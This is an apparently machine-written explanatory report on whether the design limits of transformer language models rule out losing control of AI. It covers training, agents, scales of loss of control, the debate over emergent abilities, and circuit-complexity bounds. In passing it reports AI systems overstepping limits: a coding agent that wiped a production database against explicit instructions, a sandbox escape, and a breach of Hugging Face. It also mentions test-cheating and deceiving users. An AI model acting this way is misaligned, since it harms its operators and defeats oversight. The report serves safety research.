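# Architectural limits of language models and the risk of losing control of AI

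## Language models, architectural limits and loss of control

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so does software that writes code, searches the web and carries out long tasks with little supervision. As these programs have become more capable, researchers and governments have begun to worry about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. One response is that the design of language models limits what they can do, that a system would need abilities beyond this limit to escape its operators, and that no amount of extra data or computing power will raise the limit.

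### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than on letters or whole sentences. A separate program first cuts the text into these tokens. One older OpenAI program, for instance, cuts "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts that number into a long list of numbers that the network can use in calculations.

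Almost all current language models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Like other neural networks, it consists of layers of simple computing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The largest models have trillions of weights. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant the other tokens in the text are to each token and adds information from the relevant ones. In "the key would not turn because it was rusty", attention can add information from "key" to the numbers that represent "it". Each layer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel before the next layer does the same. The developers fix the number of layers when they design the model.

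In a forward pass, a language model runs the text so far through all its layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "I like to eat", for example, "bread" gets a high probability and "rocks" a low one. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the solution to an equation. Several of the proposed limits are based on this fact.

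### How developers train it

The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and wherever it gives a low probability to the token that actually came next, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions, because many documents are lists of questions.

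Instruction tuning makes the base model more useful by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Pretraining and most instruction tuning train the model to imitate existing text, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a successful attempt that nobody had written down before.

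A model can also pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French for it. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of the proposed limits is the claim that emergent abilities are little more than in-context learning.

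A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, so that each later pass through the network can use what earlier passes produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared how well each fitted the riddle, and chose the coffee bean.

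### From model to agent

A language model on its own only produces tokens. Developers enable it to do more by connecting it to ordinary software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components.

An agent is a system of this kind that runs in a loop. The software places a goal and a list of available tools in the model's input. The model outputs a command, for instance to search the web or run code. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is complete or somebody stops it. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, many agents also have a memory, often just files where the model stores notes to retrieve later. The weights usually stay the same during a task, so the information an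 agent gathers is kept in its text and files.

### What exactly has the limit?

An architectural limit is a limit on what a system can do that comes from its design and would remain even if developers made the system larger, gave it more data and trained it for longer. Many failures are not architectural, such as when a model cannot describe last week's election because it lacks recent data, which newer data will fix.

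An architectural limit could apply to the bare model in one forward pass, to an agent with written reasoning, tools and memory, or to the systems that later research will produce, some of which may not be transformers. Arguments about the limits of "language models" often shift from one of these to another, even though a limit on one may not apply to the others.

Imagine a hypothetical model that has only enough layers to multiply a number by a single digit or add two numbers, and that treats every number as one token. It cannot correctly answer 23 × 34 in one pass, and more training will not help because the network has too few layers. But it can reach the answer by writing out intermediate steps: 23 × 4 = 92, then 23 × 30 = 690 (one digit and a zero), then 690 + 92 = 782. The model can compute each line in the passes available because the earlier results are now part of the text. With a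 calculator the task is even easier, since the model only has to copy 23 and 34 into a command. An agent can therefore multiply these numbers even though the limit on a single pass remains.

The example works because the problem splits into small steps and the model can find them, but neither is guaranteed. Some problems might need impossibly many steps, or a small risk of error at each step might ruin a long calculation. So a limit on the forward pass might also apply to the agent, but showing this takes a separate argument beyond a proof about the forward pass.

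Conclusions about present agents need a further argument before they extend to later systems. A theorem about transformers applies only to networks that meet its assumptions, and designers can build networks that don't. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released for download, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The rest are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running state from token to token. Whether a given theorem covers such a hybrid depends on the theorem's assumptions.

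### Escape and loss of control

An AI system escapes when it gets out of the computing environment its operators meant to keep it in, whether or not it can keep running outside it. Escape does not require copying the model. An agent may send commands to machines on the open internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can still stop the agent by switching those servers off.

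A system can therefore escape without a loss of control. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) mentions in passing that OpenAI shut down an internal deployment once it realised the system had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

People can also lose control of AI systems that are still running where their operators put them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them. They may stop because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because they trust the systems so much that they no longer check them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes where this could end, with essential infrastructure and markets depending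 on AI so heavily that no one can disentangle them without risking collapse. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

Writers use the term "loss of control" very loosely. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complains of a "very wide spectrum", and in the loosest usage a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails counts. Official definitions also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus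 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same words. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that an AI system that cheats on a test could count under the European definition but not under the other.

Their remedy is a scale of degrees. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rank scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrive at three degrees:

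- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The upper boundary is damage of about $1.4 billion, which is a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to pull the systems offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
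- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The four scenarios here all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the company Hugging Face, which observers described to Booth as the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. By Stix and colleagues' thresholds, the breach was probably a deviation.

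The scale is useful but rougher than it looks. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so in practice the plot has one axis and cannot separate a disaster that ends quickly from a mild nuisance that nobody can end. They also leave out gradual disempowerment, which covers much of passive loss of control. A future in which people live on under systems they can never again switch off has no obvious place on the scale, since it is permanent but not an extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, instead distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and notes that the impossible ones need not end in extinction. This distinction is closer to the ordinary meaning of "control", though the degrees of Stix and colleagues are better for describing how much harm is at stake.

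*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) also has a scale from 0 to 5, but it mainly tracks how far warning signs have spread. The lower levels range from no warning signs, through laboratory findings, to repeated incidents in real use. The control mechanisms themselves have failed only at level 5.

### The argument in steps

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss of control would require three conditions: AI systems have sufficient abilities, they have a propensity to use those abilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, mostly addresses propensity. Control is broader than alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues,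 2026) explains that a fully aligned system stays controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control.

The argument from architectural limits goes after ability alone. It is an inability argument, a case that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm, and the same 2026 report records that some experts do hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities. Spelled out for language models, it runs:

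1. Loss of control requires an AI system to have certain abilities, such as planning and acting on its own over long periods, concealing what it does from its overseers, and evading attempts to regain control.
2. Language models cannot gain these abilities, because their design imposes limits that scaling does not remove.
3. Therefore language models do not pose this danger.

If the first two steps are true and the terms keep the same meaning throughout, the conclusion follows. Showing that just one of the abilities is out of reach would be enough, provided that loss of control requires that ability and no other can substitute for it. But each step has a strong reading and a weak one. Step 1 is plausible for active loss of control but much less plausible for passive loss of control, where the system need not evade anyone. Step 2 might be true of the forward pass but false of the agent. Even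 if step 3 holds for every agent that runs on a present-day language model, it does not cover later systems.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Four sections examine it, one for each proposed limit: "Whether emergent abilities are only in-context learning", "What a transformer can compute in one pass, with written reasoning and with tools", "Whether errors add up over long tasks" and "Whether models can go beyond their training data". "Whether progress would stop at the limit" covers whether the conclusion in step 3 could extend to later systems. "What escape requires and which steps models have carried out" covers step 1. The sections on the estimated risk and on alignment research cover how much of step 3 would follow if a limit were proved, and what alignment research would still have to do.

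## Whether emergent abilities are only in-context learning

Large language models can do things nobody trained them to do, and they can do more of them than small models can. Some researchers fear that a dangerous ability could one day appear in the same way, without warning. One research group argues that these abilities come almost entirely from in-context learning, so a model can do only what its prompt asks for. If that is right, language models would have a limit that scaling them up does not remove.

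### Abilities that arrive with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started the debate by collecting dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that appears unpredictably in larger models. As model size increases, scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing and then rise steeply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 2020 got almost no short sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), when the score jumped.

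Another of their examples concerns architectural limits. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the design, since GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. But Google later trained PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance, so the problem was scale rather than architecture. Wei and colleagues add that some abilities may never emerge, for instance on tasks very far from anything in the training data.

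They also warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, and mentioned inadvertent deception as one possibility. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. If the skill grew gradually, developers would have time to prepare. If it appeared suddenly, they might not even notice, because they don't test for abilities they haven't thought of.

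### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of a point is *p*¹⁰.

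| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 0.11 to 0.60, while the number of wrong tokens falls at a steady rate. A short test exaggerates the effect. The model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a hundred questions and appear to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent, but treating them as if they were still reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

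*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tests whether abilities seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. It first examines GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When wrong tokens were counted instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The paper then examines abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. The paper also produces "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by using a strict enough score.

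The paper had an effect outside the field. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked the earlier work. Stanford HAI, the AI institute at the researchers' own university, reported Schaeffer's view that the safety concern could perhaps be considered settled. The paper itself makes a narrower claim, that some of the reported abilities were not emergent, and leaves open whether language models can have other abilities that are.

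For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. A program that almost breaks into a network, for example, has not gained access. A smooth score could still give warning, but researchers devised the smooth scores only after seeing the jumps. It is far from obvious what the smooth score would be for a task like helping to plan a biological attack.

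Some jumps also remain when the score changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Results start to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold, even with smooth scores such as the probability the model gives the correct option. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a simpler counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers.

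The scoring explains many of the published jumps, but probably not all. Either way, the larger model ends up with the ability. The two sides disagree about how much warning people would get, and neither position implies a limit on what larger models can do.

### The claim that in-context learning explains them

Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed something like a limit in a paper for the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. To find out where the supposedly emergent abilities come from, they tested 18 models, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks in more than 1,000 experiments.

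"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" tried to separate a model's own ability at a task from the help of in-context learning and instruction tuning. To exclude both, it tested base models without giving them examples. Only 2 of the 14 tasks that earlier work had classed as emergent still showed emergence. The paper attributed the rest to in-context learning, and argued that instruction-tuned models use the same mechanism when they follow an instruction.

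From this they inferred that language models are not dangerous in the way people had feared. The University of Bath (2024), where co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi works, announced that such models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. According to the announcement, models would get better at following detailed prompts as they grew but were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Tayyar Madabushi said that the study disproved the fear of a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more guarded: "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Both named fake news as a real danger, and Tayyar Madabushi added fraud. The forecast about reasoning has not held up, as the results in "Whether models can go beyond their training data"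 show.

The experiment has a problem even before any inference to safety. A base model that gets a question and no examples may fail because nothing in the prompt shows what kind of answer to produce, and such a failure does not show that it lacks the ability. In a later paper from the same group, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) gave school mathematics problems to the base version of Llama-2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Without examples, it got 0.7% right, far below the 25% the paper lists as the level of guessing, so it was presumably not even answering in the right form. With examples in the prompt and the same weights, it got 58% right.

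### Base models and their tuned versions

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which can answer without examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wanted to know whether tuning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at understanding the request. They tuned 90 models, all from three base models: Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 13 billion, and Mistral 7B. The main tuning data covered 37 language tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions about a passage. They then compared five set-ups on 21 tasks:

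- the base model without examples, as a control
- the base model with real examples of the task in its prompt
- the tuned model without examples
- a model tuned to write its own examples before it answers
- the base model with the examples that this other model had written

The table gives some of their results for Llama-2 13B, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, real examples | Tuned, no examples |
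|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 19 | 29 | 27 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (in the tuning data) | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (not in the tuning data) | 50 | 52 | 51 | 62 |

In the first three rows, which come from BIG-Bench, the tuned model does about as well as the base model with examples, and where one scores at the level of guessing, the other does too. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models can solve only tasks that base models can solve with examples.

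They measured the similarity over all tasks with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the tasks by score in each set-up and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They report significant correlations between the base and tuned versions of all three base models. A smaller experiment, on whether one text follows from another, gave more mixed results. The tuned model's scores correlated at 0.71 with those of the base model that used machine-written examples. The scores of the model that wrote those examples correlated with the same base model's scores at only 0.36, which could easily be chance.

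They also tried to break the pattern by making the wording of the prompts increasingly convoluted, replacing informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1", and translating the prompts into Scottish Gaelic. Base and tuned models got worse together. In Gaelic, both fell to about chance on the questions about social situations.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limit what both base and tuned models can do. Earlier research had linked base models' abilities to patterns in their pretraining data. If tuned models' performance rises and falls with that of their base versions, they argue, the same must be true of tuned models, with some extra influence from the tuning data. They say that models extrapolate from their data rather than merely reciting it, and they call this "undeniably powerful" when the data include the whole web. But they hold that extrapolation only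 extends existing patterns and does not allow truly novel inferences, so they consider worries about an existential threat overstated.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A high correlation means that the same tasks are hard for both versions, but one version could still be much better than the other. Similarly, the ranking of pupils in a class may hardly change over a year in which they all learn a great deal. Part of the correlation may also come from the tests themselves, since guessing earns 50% on some and 14% on others.

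The last two rows of the table fit the conclusion badly. The fourth row is easy to explain, because the tuning data included that task. The fifth task was not in the tuning data, yet the tuned model scores clearly above chance on it, while the base model with examples does no better than guessing. In a separate experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues removed every task of this type from the tuning data, and the tuned model reached 66%. At least here, tuning seems to have done more than make the request clearer.

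The experiments also did not vary the pretraining data, which Meta and Mistral have not published, so the claim that this data determines the bound rests on other people's work on base models. Even if the claim is true, the bound is not an architectural limit in the sense of this report, because a developer could move it by adding data. The experiments used small models from 2023 and no reinforcement learning. The section "Whether models can go beyond their training data" covers whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

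### Abilities that appear at random points in training

One of Lu's co-authors has defended the safety argument by saying that in-context learning improves predictably as models grow. If the other abilities come from in-context learning, they should be predictable too. But experiments from 2026 on how models acquire the basic components of in-context learning suggest that this predictability does not hold for individual training runs.

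*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. The tasks are simple. The model has to supply the last number of a string that appeared in full earlier in the prompt, complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

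For each run they searched for the first saved copy of the model whose most probable next token was correct. This point varied widely between runs of the same size. Larger models reached it earlier on average, and all ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, while some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous score, stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, saved copies were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000 steps in total. Schaeffer's objection about scoring therefore does not apply here.

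The model's attention changed when the copying ability appeared. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work side by side, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens it draws information from. Two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus it, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

To test whether these patterns cause the ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy of the model without the ability and the first one with it. For each head in turn, they gave the earlier model the later model's attention pattern, changed nothing else, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. When they patched in the patterns of the 16 most influential heads at once, the earlier model gained most of the missing performance. It could already do the rest of the computation, so the attention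 patterns were the bottleneck.

These patterns may appear suddenly because they are hard to find. In artificial tasks with a known correct pattern, Baherwani and colleagues found that longer inputs made the pattern much harder to find. With a long enough input, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps on a task it had learned easily with shorter inputs. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the model learned it almost at once.

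Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had already found that chance plays a similar role at the end of training. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split remained visible under continuous scores. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but researchers usually train only one model per size, so chance may determine whether they see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues found the same split in the language model Qwen2.5, in its version with half a billion parameters, when they reset part of the network and retrained it 80 times on multiple-choice questions. The version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the multiple-choice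 format every time.

Failing to find a dangerous ability in a smaller model is therefore little evidence that the larger one lacks it. The same is true of tests on an earlier copy of the model and, near the threshold, even of tests on a model of the same size from another training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that developers can predict a model's total loss before training, but that the same method fails for individual abilities because of sudden transitions.

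Looking inside the network may help forecast when an ability will emerge. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and tracked the attention head that draws on the previous token. This head forms before the model can continue a repeated sequence, and tracking it gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training run, compared with 50 steps for a rule based on the loss. But in an artificial language where attention to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could never acquire the ability. Howe fixed this by combining two signals. The method needs a known precursor for each ability, so researchers would first have to find one for an ability such as breaking into computer networks.

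All of these experiments use small models, mostly on elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to more sophisticated abilities. Breaking into a computer network, for example, takes many separate skills. If each skill arrives suddenly but at a different time, the overall ability might still grow fairly smoothly, much as total loss does. Dangerous abilities could therefore appear suddenly, but neither this nor the predictability that Lu's co-author relies on has been established.

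### Whether the explanation makes models safe

Even if Lu and colleagues are right that in-context learning accounts for every ability that anyone has called emergent, a model that can find software flaws when prompted still has that ability. An inability argument works only if the model cannot do the harmful thing under the conditions in which people actually use it, and hardly anyone uses an untuned model without examples.

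The authors reply that they were addressing a narrower fear. One of them said that the paper is about latent hazardous abilities, and that they found no evidence of models planning or reasoning independently of what their prompts require. The same author attributed a language model's reported deception of its users under pressure to careful prompting rather than to any attempt by the model to deceive. That may correctly explain the cause, but the users would still have been deceived.

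This author also holds that a task models can solve through prompting is not really emergent, and that the same will be true of any new task they solve. On this definition, no future ability, however dangerous, could count against the thesis. The thesis therefore does not rule out any ability, so it cannot support step 2 of the argument from architectural limits, which requires ruling some abilities out.

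The reply also depends on the assumption that a person writes the prompt and so controls what the model does. In an agent, a person may write one goal, and most of the text the model then reads comes from its own earlier output, from tools or from other models. Tayyar Madabushi advised users to spell out what they want and to provide examples, but a model can do this for another model. In the experiments of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, examples written by a tuned model raised the score of the base version of Llama-2 13B from 0.7% to 52% on the school mathematics problems, and from 37% to 54% on the questions about social situations. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were also running on prompts, as language models always do.

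Finally, attributing an ability to in-context learning doesn't limit how strong it can become. In-context learning gets stronger as models grow, as Lu's co-author agrees, and neither paper identifies a point where it stops improving. If it is the source of most abilities, the case for caution is arguably stronger, because a better prompt could bring out abilities that developers missed in a model they had already released. This has happened before. CSET notes that asking models to "think step by step" made them much better at mathematical tasks with no further training, and that evaluations can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent.

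The paper's stronger point is that a language model does nothing until it receives some input. This is a reason to doubt that a model would start planning an escape unprompted. But it doesn't settle what an agent will do to pursue a goal someone has given it, or whether its operators would approve. That depends on the agent's propensities, which an argument that models lack the necessary abilities was supposed to make irrelevant.

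## What a transformer can compute in one pass, with written reasoning and with tools

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single forward pass, whereas in-context learning sets no known ceiling on what larger models can do. Theorists have proved several such limits on a single pass. These are the best candidates for an architectural limit because they hold for every possible setting of the weights, but most no longer hold once the model can write out its reasoning or call a program.

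### Why the number of layers matters

Suppose that five objects, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists n swaps, and the model must give the final order. With three swaps, the task looks like this:

- start: A B C D E
- swap positions 1 and 2: B A C D E
- swap positions 2 and 4: B D C A E
- swap positions 1 and 5: E D C A B

Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so a person would work through the list from top to bottom. In a transformer, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. If every swap took one layer, a model with 80 layers could compute the result of at most 80 swaps.

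The network needs fewer layers if it combines the swaps in pairs. In the first round, it combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on. In the next round, it combines these rearrangements in pairs. Each round halves the number that remain, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. In general, n swaps take about log₂ n rounds.

The number of rounds still grows with n, while the number of layers stays the same. One pass should therefore fail once n is large enough, unless there is a shortcut that takes the same number of rounds for any n. Many problems have one. For example, a network can find out whether a list contains an even number of swaps by counting them all at once. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the swapping task with four objects or fewer. Nobody has found one for five objects, and most theorists believe none exists.

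### The circuit class TC⁰

Complexity theorists describe such problems with circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function of zeros and ones. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. A gate can take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are ones, so it can count. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are in TC⁰.

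The class NC¹ contains all of TC⁰. Its circuits use gates with only two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to log n. Combining swaps in pairs works within these limits, so the swapping task is in NC¹. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹. The conjecture is that they cannot, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

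Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, each layer adds up many numbers in parallel, which counting gates can do at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth. If the conjecture is true, no transformer can solve the swapping task for every n in one pass, whatever its weights. Under similar conjectures, one pass also cannot solve systems of linear equations or decide whether a logical formula can be true.

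The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows at most in proportion to log n. That is enough to give every token position its own number (20 bits for a million positions). The assumption is realistic, since actual models use 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) also relaxes this assumption, extending the bound to precision far beyond anything practical. A more important assumption is that the model answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

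### How long the list has to be

The result applies to inputs that are "large enough", so a model may solve the same problem easily when n is small. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, works out what counts as small. It covers regular languages, which are problems that a machine can solve by reading one symbol at a time and keeping track of a fixed number of states. The swapping task is one of these problems, and its states are the 120 possible orders of five objects.

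Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with suitable weights, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires about four more layers. If each swap takes one token, a model with 80 layers, as many as Llama 3.1 70B has, could in principle follow hundreds of thousands of swaps in a single pass. These figures are guarantees from one particular construction, and better weights might handle longer inputs at the same depth. When they trained networks on hard regular languages, the required depth also grew with the logarithm of the length.

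*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on the unproved conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, each depending on the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers must be very wide to solve it on long prompts, whereas one with L + 1 layers can be narrow. This is a mathematical advance, but it applies only at sizes far from practice. The number of attention heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits per number, must be at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is the prompt length in tokens. For a small model with two layers and a product of 1,000, the prompt would need at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The task may well become hard at much shorter lengths, but the theorem does not show this.

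### Writing the order down

Suppose the model now writes down the new order after each swap. To produce the next line, it needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap in the list. Each line takes the same small computation, which a few layers can do. As with the earlier multiplication of 23 and 34, the number of dependent steps can now grow with the number of passes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a given number of written steps adds:

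| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and nothing that needs more than about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | All regular languages, including the swapping task |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of n |

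P is a large class that includes sorting, finding the shortest route between two places and most of what everyday software does. The positive results in the table assume slightly idealised versions of attention and of the step that rescales numbers between layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), almost every known result for transformers without a chain of thought stays inside TC⁰, while a transformer with an unlimited chain can simulate any computer program.

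The same difference appears when researchers train small networks. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine a series of rearrangements, to square a number repeatedly and to evaluate logic circuits. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, but without written steps they needed a great many layers or failed completely. A single layer was enough for the simplest version of modular addition, a task that a network can easily do in parallel.

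Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a modest increase in the number of written reasoning steps, say from n² to n²·¹, lets transformers solve problems that none could solve with the smaller number. Their proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. The result also means that no fixed power of n is enough steps for every problem in P, but the same is true of running time on ordinary computers.

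Written steps take time and money. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps would require a billion passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider such long chains probably impractical for a large model. Because of the bound on a single pass, a model has to write out long chains of dependent steps in text that people may be able to read, which matters for oversight ("What a limit would mean for alignment research").

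### Combining two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit on a much more ordinary task. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each mother, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to compose two functions: it finds that John's mother is Helen and then that Helen is a doctor. The theorem covers a transformer with one layer. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the amount of numbers each head outputs and p the number of bits in each of them. If

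H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

the layer must give wrong answers to some of these questions.

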